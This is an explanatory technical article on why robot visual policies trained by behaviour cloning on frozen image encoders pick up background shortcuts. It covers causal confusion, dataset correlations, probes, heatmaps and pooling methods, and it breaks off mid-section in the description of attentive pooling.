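# Spurious correlations in learned visual policies: what linear probes and attention heatmaps on frozen encoders can show

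## What is a frozen-encoder policy, and what counts as an irrelevant image region?

A visual policy is a learned function that maps camera images, and sometimes other sensor readings, to robot actions, such as a small displacement of the gripper or target angles for the arm's joints. The usual way to train one is behaviour cloning. A person or a scripted controller performs the task repeatedly, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded action for each image.

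Many visual policies consist of two networks. The first, the encoder, is a large image network already trained on photographs or video, often for purposes other than robotics. It turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The second, the policy head, turns those numbers into an action. The encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the head learns.

A robot running such a policy may reliably pick up a cup on the table used in the demonstrations but miss it on a table with a different pattern, even though the pattern has no bearing on how to pick up a cup. Researchers often use linear probes and attention heatmaps to trace such failures. A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen property, such as the table's pattern, from the encoder's output. An attention heatmap shows how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the image. Neither tool measures the robot's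 action, so neither directly shows what the policy depends on.

### From image to action

The encoder is often a vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced for image recognition. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image 224 pixels on a side, with 16-pixel patches, yields a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map $\mathbf{E}$ turns them into a vector of fixed length, the patch token. The network puts one further vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It then adds a position embedding to every token, a learned vector that records the token's place:

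$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}^1\mathbf{E};\ \mathbf{x}^2\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}^N\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$$

These 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the common "Base" size. Each layer mixes information between tokens and then transforms each token separately. A patch token at the last layer may therefore contain information from anywhere in the image, not just from its own square. The class token corresponds to no patch. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its role as gathering information from the whole sequence.

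Pooling then condenses the tokens into one vector for the head, called the embedding. The simplest method keeps the class token and discards the rest. Another averages the patch tokens, and a third combines them using weights learned during policy training. For a Base-size encoder, the embedding has 768 numbers, compared with roughly 150,000 colour values in the image.

The head usually receives the robot's joint positions as well. In their tests of the encoder R3M, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, joined the embedding $z_t$ and the joint readings $p_t$ end to end and passed them to a network of two layers. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, used four layers, with a final function that keeps each action within fixed limits. Training minimises the squared difference between the expert's action $a_t$ and the policy's:

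$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,p_t,\,a_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \big\|\,a_t - \psi_{\phi}\big(f_{\theta^*}(o_t),\,p_t\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations, $f$ the encoder with its pooling step and $\psi$ the head. The star on $\theta^*$ marks the encoder's weights as fixed. Training adjusts only $\phi$, which contains the head's weights and, if pooling is learned, the pooling weights. The demonstrations therefore cannot remove anything from the encoder's output, and the head can only learn to give some of it little weight.

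The frozen encoder often has far more weights than the trained part of the policy. In one policy reported in *JEPA Dots* (2026), the frozen visual encoder holds 86.8 million of the 92.4 million weights for vision and control, so training adjusts about 6% of them.

Current systems often depart from this simple pipeline. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders using a head that reads every patch token but never receives the class token. This head has about 140 to 156 million weights, more than many of the encoders. With DINOv2 as the encoder, averaging the patches of each camera view into one vector and retraining the head reduced success on twelve simulated kitchen tasks from 32% to 10%. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports better task progress when the head has access to all the visual tokens than when it receives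 one class token per image. That system also trains the encoder, at a reduced learning rate. The default policy in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) drops the class token and fine-tunes its DINOv2 encoder rather than freezing it. Findings about a class token may therefore not apply to a policy that never receives one.

### Attention

The mixing step inside each transformer layer is attention, and heatmaps are pictures of its weights. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out, learned linear maps turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

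$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, which is divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$ to keep it from growing too large. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new content is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, in parallel (twelve in the Base size), each with its own learned maps. These attention heads are separate from the policy head. To draw a heatmap, a researcher lays out one token's weights on the patch grid. Caron and colleagues did this with the class token in the last layer and found that the heatmaps traced the outlines of objects, although the network had been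 trained without labels.

### The main encoders, and why people freeze them

A handful of encoder families recur in this literature. They differ mainly in what their pretraining rewarded:

- **DINO models** learn from unlabelled images. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of the student's own past weights, across different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 adds the prediction of hidden patches. The newest member, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present in *DINOv3*, aims explicitly at strong results while frozen.
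- **CLIP** learns to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the web.
- **MAE**, the masked autoencoder, learns to fill in parts of an image that the training procedure has hidden.
- **R3M** learns from first-person video of people at everyday tasks. It places frames close together in its output if they are close in time, and ties them to a description of the activity. It is a convolutional network, so it has no patch tokens or class token.
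- **VC-1** applies the MAE method to frames from over 4,000 hours of first-person video, together with the ImageNet photographs.

None of these is best at everything. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced VC-1 in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*. They tested frozen encoders on 17 tasks and found that the best encoder depended on the type of task. The same holds on real hardware. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy design on top of several frozen encoders for a robot with two dexterous hands. With DINOv2, the robot succeeded at pouring 81% of the time but at folding shorts only 23% of the time. With MVP, an encoder of the MAE type, it succeeded 94% of the time at dispensing soap and 2% at picking up fruit.

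People freeze encoders chiefly because demonstrations are hard to collect in large numbers, and a small head is much easier to train from a few dozen recordings than a network with tens of millions of weights. Nair and colleagues froze R3M and taught a robot arm tasks such as folding a towel in a real, cluttered apartment, using 20 demonstrations per task. Freezing also saves computation, because training does not have to pass corrections back through the encoder. Siméoni and colleagues add that a single pass through a frozen network can serve several tasks at once. Tsagkas and colleagues recommend freezing because training on a narrow set of demonstrations could damage general features that took millions of images to learn.

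Freezing an encoder can also make a policy less successful. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, compared four frozen encoders with networks trained from scratch on 200 demonstrations per task, and found that the frozen versions did 42% worse on average. Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved all five encoders they tested, in both of their test suites. Freezing is therefore better seen as a way to save resources than as a way to improve performance. These comparisons measured success under conditions like those in training, so they do not show whether freezing an encoder makes a policy more or less dependent on the background.

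### Relevant factors, irrelevant factors and reliance

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, treat each observation $x$ as generated from two sets of factors, $x = g(u, v)$. The task-relevant factors $u$ causally influence the right action, such as the position of the cup. The task-irrelevant factors $v$ are all the others, such as the colour of the wall. Once $u$ is known, $v$ makes no difference to what the expert does, so $p(a \mid x) = p(a \mid u)$.

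A spurious correlation is a statistical link between $v$ and the action $a$ in the training data. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, measure it by the mutual information $I_{\text{train}}(a, v)$, which is zero exactly when $v$ does not help predict $a$. Suppose the cup is on the left of an oak table in half of the demonstrations and on the right of a white table in the other half. The table's colour then perfectly predicts the direction of the reach but does not cause it.

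Reliance is a property of the policy. A policy $\pi$ relies on $v$ if its action changes when $v$ changes and all else stays the same, that is, if for some $u$ and some pair $v, v'$

$$\pi\big(g(u, v)\big) \neq \pi\big(g(u, v')\big)$$

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises the absence of reliance as counterfactual invariance. That paper uses "spurious correlation" for the model's dependence, while here the term refers only to the data. By the strict definition, any change in the action counts as reliance, even a shift of a fraction of a millimetre. In practice, the size of the change matters, and so does whether the task can tolerate it.

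Correlation in the data and reliance in the policy can each occur without the other. A policy trained on the two tables above might still find the cup by its shape and ignore the colour. Conversely, a factor that never varied in training has no correlation with anything, yet the policy may fail when it does vary. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports that success fell to 45.8% when the experimenters changed the pose of the robot's head camera, which had been fixed throughout the dataset. Statistics on a model's outputs do not settle whether it relies on a factor either. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that counterfactual invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that these independences do not guarantee invariance or even limit how far a model departs from it.

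### Why relevance does not belong to pixels

The definitions above apply to factors, but a heatmap marks image regions, and one region can contain both relevant and irrelevant factors. A tabletop's colour has no effect on how to grasp a cup standing on it, but its height determines how far the gripper must descend. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) counts table height among the physical factors that can alter a grasping or placing motion, and varies table texture separately. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (2022) also separates the two, testing a robot arm that lifts a sponge out of a bin on unseen heights and, in a different test, on unseen textures. Height and texture occupy the same image patches, however, so a heatmap that highlights the table does not show which of them the network is responding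 to.

An image region is irrelevant only if no change to it that could occur in the task would alter the correct action. A distant wall is usually irrelevant. A tabletop is relevant if its height can vary, and even its colour matters if the instruction is to put the cup on the red table. Wu and colleagues count the position of a drawer handle among the background details that disturbed a policy's predictions, but the handle is one of the most relevant things in view for a robot that must pull the drawer open.

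Shadows are even harder to classify. Suppose a lamp shines at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizontal and the gripper is at height $h$ over the table. The gripper's shadow falls at a distance of $h / \tan\alpha$ from the point directly beneath it. This gap shrinks as the gripper descends and reaches zero at contact. In an overhead camera's image, the gripper hardly moves during the descent, so the gap may be the clearest sign of height. But moving the lamp changes $\alpha$, and a policy that learned the old relation between gap and height will then misjudge the height. If the policy also receives joint positions and the table's height never changes, the gripper's height can be computed from the arm's geometry, so the shadow adds no information about it.

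Experimenters generally treat lighting as a nuisance. Sharma and colleagues added a bulb that cast shadows across the workspace, and average success over three tasks fell from 52% to 6% with the MVP encoder and from 81% to 51% with their own. The bulb also brightened the scene, so the drops cannot be attributed to shadows alone.

Xing and colleagues count camera position as an irrelevant factor because the correct arm motion is the same wherever the camera is. But the cup's location in the image depends on the positions of both the cup and the camera, so a policy that ignored the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place when the camera moved. A policy can therefore need information about an irrelevant factor to work out a relevant one, and the presence of that information in a network is not in itself a fault.

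### Three separate questions

We can ask three questions about the pattern on the tabletop. The first is whether the embedding contains it, meaning that a probe can recover the pattern from the embedding. It may well, since *All-For-One* (2026) notes that representations not optimised for manipulation may retain background information of little relevance to the task. The second is whether the encoder gives much attention weight to the table's patches. The third is whether the policy uses the pattern, so that a new tablecloth changes the action.

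The first two questions can have the same answers for policies that behave quite differently. Two policies that share a frozen encoder and the same fixed pooling get identical embeddings and encoder attention maps from the same image. One policy may still change its action when the tablecloth changes while the other does not, because their heads have different weights.

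## Why would a policy learn to use the background at all?

Suppose a robot must reach for a cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands exactly 20 cm to the cup's left. Let $c$ be the cup's position along the table, measured from the middle, and let $b$ be the point 20 cm to the right of the bowl. Then $b = c$ throughout the training data. The expert reaches to $c$ and ignores the bowl, but the bowl's position still predicts the reach perfectly.

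Suppose also that the encoder turns each image into just two numbers, $x_1 = c$ and $x_2 = 3b$. The factor of 3 means that the embedding changes more when the bowl moves than when the cup does, perhaps because the bowl takes up more of the image. A linear probe could read either position from these numbers. The policy head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

$$a = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1c + 3w_2b$$

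Because $b = c$ in training, the head reproduces every demonstration exactly whenever $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. The weights (1, 0) meet this condition using only the cup, and (0, 1/3) meet it using only the bowl. Infinitely many mixtures of the two also give zero training error.

Which solution the head ends up with depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With squared error, the change is proportional to the remaining error times the feature that the weight multiplies. Here $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, so $w_2$ always changes three times as much as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, then $w_2 = 3w_1$ at every step, and the only such pair that fits the data is (0.1, 0.3). This is also the smallest solution: its squared weights add up to 0.10, compared with 0.11 for (0, 1/3) and 1 for (1, 0). The finished policy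 is

$$a = 0.1c + 0.9b$$

If only the bowl now moves by 10 cm, the reach shifts by 9 cm. If only the cup moves by 10 cm, the reach shifts by 1 cm and the gripper misses.

More generally, if $x_2 = sb$, the bowl's share of the reach is $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 10% for $s = 1/3$, 50% for $s = 1$ and 99% for $s = 10$. The policy relies more on the stronger feature, whether or not it is the relevant one. Other training procedures change the shares, but the stronger feature still gets the larger one. For example, Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient, so the two weights grow equally. For $s = 3$, they reach (0.25, 0.25), and the reach becomes $0.25c + 0.75b$.

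A policy can learn to rely on the bowl even if the correlation is imperfect. A single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else leaves (1, 0) as the only exact solution, but gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. Suppose the bowl strays from its usual place at random, with a standard deviation one tenth of the cup's. By the time the weights are near (0.1, 0.3), the mean squared error has fallen by more than 99%, and training removes the rest at a rate about 1,100 times slower. If training stops when the error seems to have levelled off, the policy will mostly follow the bowl.

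Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, also use the example of a cup and a bowl, and they state the problem for any number of inputs. They stack the robot's joint states and camera images from all the demonstrations into a matrix $[X\,Y]$. If some inputs always vary together, the learned weights can take the form

$$\hat{W} = W^* + V, \qquad [X\,Y]\,V = 0$$

where $W^*$ contains the expert's weights and $V$ is any set of weights whose effects cancel out on the training data. (Mathematicians say that $V$ lies in the null space of the matrix.) In the example above, $W^*$ is (1, 0) and $V$ is (−0.9, 0.3). The effect of $V$ on the action is $0.9(b - c)$, which is zero until the bowl and the cup move separately. Collecting more demonstrations with the same arrangement does not help, since the effects of $V$ cancel out on those too.

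This argument applies directly to a linear head on a frozen encoder, with the embedding in place of the image. It is only a guide for most real heads, which have nonlinear layers. Xing and colleagues analyse the gradient of a linear model in a similar way and suggest that deep policies also favour whichever factor varies on the larger scale.

Dai and colleagues built correlations of this kind into four tasks on a real robot arm. In one, the arm learned to pick up a cup from 20 demonstrations, all with a bowl in front of the cup. In another, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button that the arm had to press. In their method, the demonstrator marks or names the relevant objects, and the rest of the image is blacked out during part of the training. This method succeeded more often than two alternatives on all four tasks. Dai and colleagues rearranged the irrelevant objects in every test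 trial and reported success rates separately for targets in familiar and new parts of the table. But they did not test the policies with the objects arranged as in training, so the results do not show how many of the failures came from the broken correlation.

### Causal confusion

Researchers call this kind of failure causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Giving an imitator more information can make it worse, as the paper illustrates with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and an identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

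To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for several standard control problems. For Atari games, they drew a symbol for it in a corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the symbol was better at predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations it had not trained on, but it scored lower when playing. The paper also cites a similar result from an earlier study of simulated driving. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it scored 145 on distance driven, compared with 269, and had almost twice as many collisions.

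Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations, the usual safeguard against overfitting, does not detect reliance on the background. The held-out demonstrations come from the same expert in the same surroundings, so they contain the same correlations.

Unlike the bowl, which causes trouble only after someone moves it, the brake light depends on the policy's own actions. The correlation therefore breaks as soon as the policy takes over from the expert, and a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking.

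De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset of the inputs. They then find the right subset by asking the expert what to do in selected situations, or by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the rewards. Both methods add information that the original demonstrations lack.

Current systems still have this problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct the actions of a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. They trained the network on moments when a human operator took over. It received image features from a frozen DINOv3 encoder. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the VLA succeeded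 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the corrections. When the small network also received the VLA's upcoming action as input, success fell to 40%.

Guo and colleagues attribute this result to the training target, which is the operator's action minus the VLA's. If the small network receives the VLA's action as input, it can learn to output that action with the sign reversed. This cancels the VLA's contribution, so the small network must learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers. They prove that the task becomes equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning. The proof does not show that behaviour cloning must fail, so the poor result also reflects how little data the network had.

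Guo and colleagues mention an earlier paper that attributes such failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. On this account, a policy's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations do not cover. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially in driving. But this kind of covariate shift cannot explain the cup and bowl example, because the reach is wrong from the first action.

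Some researchers use the term more broadly. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training, and their positions and colours never changed. The policy completed the transfer 89% of the time with these cubes present and 23% of the time without them. With the cubes removed, it still touched the red cube in 87% of trials but usually failed to lift it or hand it over.

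Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious correlations, but these cubes never varied, so they were not correlated with the action. They can still affect the policy's output. In a linear head, for example, a feature that is the same in every training image acts as a constant, which the head can use to supply part of the average action. Removing the cubes then removes that part from every action. The image without cubes may also have been too unfamiliar for the network to process well.

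Varying the number of extra cubes during training, as well as their positions and colours, solved most of the problem. When every training scene had six cubes in changing positions and colours, success on the empty table rose only to 34%. When the number also varied evenly from one to six, success reached 91%, although the policy had never seen a table with no extra cubes.

### How datasets create the correlation

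Merging data from different laboratories can create such correlations by accident. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory had its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Of about 182,000 distinct task instructions, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. The scene's appearance therefore identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the robot's likely task. Accidental correlations also occur within single sub-datasets. In one, the background changed as people moved about the laboratory, and the task happened to change at the same times.

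Xing and colleagues took three policies trained on this collection and instructed them, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently moved to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different sub-dataset.

To analyse the problem, they consider a dataset made of two equally large halves. As before, $u$ is task-relevant (say, which object to pick up) and $v$ is not (say, the camera's viewpoint). Within each half, $u$ and $v$ vary independently, and the two halves have no objects or viewpoints in common. The strength of the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

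$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other. $C$ is the total variety within the halves, the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ in each half.

The viewpoint reveals which half a recording comes from and nothing else about the object. This is one bit of information, so $I = 1$. Having two halves also adds one bit to the overall entropy of each factor, so $H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2$. Dividing 2 by this sum gives the formula, $4/(C+4)$.

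If each half has only one object and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1. If each half has four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints, $C = 8$ bits and the correlation is 1/3. The mutual information between object and viewpoint is one bit in both cases. But in the second case, knowing the viewpoint still leaves four possible objects, so a policy that used only the viewpoint would fit the training data badly.

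A second result covers halves that share some objects or viewpoints:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{interleave}}}{C + 4 - C_{\text{interleave}}}$$

The overlap $C_{\text{interleave}}$ runs from 0, when the halves have nothing in common, to 4, when they have the same objects and viewpoints. At complete overlap the formula gives a correlation of zero, but the proof works only if the shared objects and viewpoints are equally common in both halves, a condition that the paper does not state. Suppose both halves contain objects A and B and viewpoints A and B, but object A and viewpoint A each appear in 90% of recordings in the first half and 10% in the second. The true correlation is then 0.32, so sharing a few examples between the halves is not enough to remove it if the proportions stay this uneven.

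Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl's starting place varied along with the instruction. They created two sub-datasets, each with its own starting places and its own range of camera angles, and trained policies on both together. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped, which made the conditions out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning different from those in training. A policy that had linked camera angles to starting places would reach for the wrong spot. Human judges scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for no shortcut, and the average score is called the "shortcut degree".

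The experiment tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small VLA; and π0, a larger VLA already trained on a lot of robot data. For all three, the shortcut degree fell when the camera angles varied more within each sub-dataset, and when the two ranges of angles were closer together. Success on the swapped pairings rose from zero as the data improved, but only after the policies had started relying less on the shortcut. Adding starting places helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to indicate what mattered.

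These results show that the make-up of the data can create or remove a shortcut, but not how common shortcuts are, because Xing and colleagues deliberately chose camera angles around the point where behaviour changed. Widening the range of angles also brought the training views closer to the test views, so success could have improved for that reason instead.

Variety in an irrelevant factor helps only if the factor varies independently of the task. Otherwise, more variety can make generalization worse. In one experiment with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The formula gives a correlation of 0.46 for two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, and 1 for ten, because each viewpoint then identifies the task exactly.

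The main result also held on a real robot arm with two cameras. π0 was fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction specified which one to take. When the cameras were swapped, the policy often ignored the instruction and took the bag that had been paired with that viewpoint in training.

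They then tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, as a "bridge" between the two sub-datasets. The second used an image-generation model to produce each recording from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | OOD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
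| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The bridge data eliminated the shortcut even though it never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. It weakened the correlation without removing it. If the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.4. Each viewpoint now went with two different instructions, so the policy could no longer fit the training data by viewpoint alone. The results come from only ten trials per condition, and the comparison does not include a policy trained on an equal amount of extra data without the bridge. The null-space argument implies, however, that more recordings of the original pairings would not have revealed which factor mattered.

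Editing the images can help in a similar way. In another real-robot test, a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth in front of the left camera, and a watermelon on a bare table in front of the right. Xing and colleagues digitally swapped the fruit between scenes and added the edited images to the training data, which reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25.

### Tracing a failure back to the demonstrations

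All these experiments began with a correlation the researchers already knew about. In practice, people often start with a robot that fails and have to work out why. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the demonstrations responsible, and one of its tests involved a background colour.

The robot had to take a particular book from a shelf, pulling it vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The training data contained equal numbers of both pulls, but each was more common with a certain background colour, and horizontal pulls appeared mostly with white. This is the lopsided overlap described above. Agia and colleagues then tested the policy with only a white background, varying the number and position of other books. It succeeded in only 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally when a book lay on top, which made that book fall.

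Their method estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. Let $J$ be the policy's expected score, counting 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and let $\epsilon$ be a small amount of extra weight on demonstration $\xi$ during training. The influence of the demonstration is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \left.\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

Retraining the policy to measure the effect of every demonstration would take far too long, so the method approximates each effect from gradients. For each action in a set of test runs, it estimates how much the demonstration made that action more likely. It adds these estimates for successful runs and subtracts them for failed ones. A demonstration with a negative total probably hurt the policy more than it helped.

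From 25 test runs, the method singled out horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful. Agia and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked half of the demonstrations, which left a more balanced set, and trained a new policy. It succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), compared with 11 of 25 for the original policy. The improvement supports their explanation that the white background had triggered the wrong pull. But they tested only with a white background, so the result does not show how either policy would respond to a change of colour.

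They also tried an existing method, Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones and then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. The classifier appeared to identify failures by the stacked book instead of the background. Agia (2026) reports the same mistake in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. This could have happened because the background was white in every run and so could not help the classifier separate failures from successes, while the stacked book could, since a horizontal pull goes wrong only when there is a book on top.

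## Does freezing the encoder make the problem better or worse?

There are good reasons to expect either outcome from freezing the encoder. Freezing could help because a frozen encoder cannot overfit to the demonstrations, while one with 86 million trainable weights could adapt to accidental details of 25 recordings.

But pretraining does not teach the encoder what matters for a particular robot task. A table's texture is useful for describing photographs, so the encoder's output probably contains it. The policy head must then learn to ignore it, often from a few dozen demonstrations. If all the demonstrations take place on one table, they contain no evidence that its texture is irrelevant.

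Tsagkas and colleagues accept both arguments. They keep the encoder frozen and trace the lack of robustness to pooling.

### What a pooled embedding mixes together

Suppose that pooling averages the $N$ patch tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and that the head is linear, with weights $w$. Then

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w \cdot z_i$$

The head therefore applies the same weights to every patch. It can ignore a feature across the whole image, but not in the table's patches alone. If the cup covers 4 of the 196 patches and the table covers 120, a shift in all the table's tokens moves the average 30 times as far as the same shift in the cup's tokens. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, so information about the cup's position survives only if the tokens themselves contain it, for example through their position embeddings.

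The class token also mixes information from the patches, but its attention weights differ from patch to patch, and pretraining determines how the network computes those weights. A brightly patterned tablecloth could help a DINO model match two crops of a photograph, or help CLIP match an image with its caption, while the gap between a gripper and a cup may help with neither.

The visual differences that matter for control can also be very small. *The Temporal Trap* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 frozen encoders on tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. When the gripper stops to grasp a box, only its fingers move, and they take up very few pixels. When the arm lowers its gripper to a cube and then lifts the cube, the images on the way down and up differ mainly in the cube's height. Such frames have nearly the same embeddings, although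 the correct actions may be opposite. If the joint readings do not distinguish the two moments either, a head trained on squared error will tend towards the average of the two actions.

To measure this, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They first subtracted each task's average embedding to reduce the influence of the parts of the scene that never change. Successive frames still had an average similarity of about 0.97, which is not surprising, since little happens between one frame and the next. The average similarity between any two frames of the same demonstration was also high, at 0.94. This figure is harder to interpret because they calculated it without subtracting the average embedding, so the unchanging scene contributes to it.

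Encoders with more distinct successive frames tended to give more successful policies. The correlation between similarity and success was −0.58 for the seven vision transformers and −0.53 for the seven convolutional networks. With so few encoders in each group, correlations of this size could be due to chance. An intervention gives better evidence. Tsagkas and colleagues added an encoding of the time step to the head's input, 64 numbers that tell the head how far the episode has run. Average success rose from 56% to 63%, with the encoders still frozen. Adding the embeddings of recent frames and the differences between them raised it only to 58%. Some failures of frozen-encoder policies therefore come from a poor sense of progress through the task and have nothing to do with the background. (A time step is not a practical solution, because a robot that starts halfway through a task has no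 correct value to supply.)

Small differences between frames may also make a policy more sensitive to the background. Suppose one number in the embedding differs by 0.01 between two frames whose correct actions differ by 1. A linear head that relies on this number needs a weight of 100. If a new tablecloth shifts the same number by 0.05, the action moves by 5. *The Temporal Trap* does not test new backgrounds, so it does not establish that this happens in practice.

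### Three ways to pool

All three methods below start from the encoder's last layer, a grid of $h \times w$ positions with $D$ numbers, or channels, at each position.

**Spatial softmax** keeps the location of each feature and discards its strength. For channel $d$, it turns the activations $f_{ij}^{(d)}$ into weights that add up to one over the grid, and then takes the weighted average of the coordinates:

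$$s_{ij}^{(d)} = \frac{\exp f_{ij}^{(d)}}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp f_{i'j'}^{(d)}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(d)} = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^{(d)}\, x_j, \qquad \hat{y}^{(d)} = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^{(d)}\, y_i$$

The head receives one pair of coordinates per channel. For example, a channel that responds to cups might have activations of 0, 0 and 3 at positions −1, 0 and 1 in a single row. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the coordinate is 0.86, close to the cup on the right. If a second object at the left end also produces an activation of 3, the coordinate becomes 0, where there is no cup.

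Spatial softmax can work very well when the scene does not change. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, compared pooling methods on three simulated tasks with a convolutional encoder. Spatial softmax gave 90% success with only 64 numbers per image, compared with 81% for averaging (512 numbers) and 71% for passing on the whole final grid (4,608 numbers). On a task that required hanging a tool precisely, the order reversed, with spatial softmax succeeding 4.7% of the time and the whole grid 8.7%. They argue that the final grid, with only three positions on a side, is too coarse for precise coordinates. In support of this, success rose to 11.3% when they also applied spatial softmax at several earlier layers.

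**TokenLearner** computes $M$ maps of weights from the image features $F$, using a small convolutional network $\phi_m$ for each map. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every weight between 0 and 1. Each map then produces one token, the average of the features after weighting:

$$A^{(m)} = \sigma\big(\phi_m(F)\big), \qquad T^{(m)} = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^{(m)} F_{ij}$$

The weights in a map need not add up to one, so a high weight in one place does not force the others down.

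**Attentive Feature Aggregation (AFA)** is the method that Tsagkas and colleagues propose. It adds one attention layer after the frozen encoder. The query in this layer does not come from a token. It is a vector $q$ that policy training adjusts and that then stays the same for every image:

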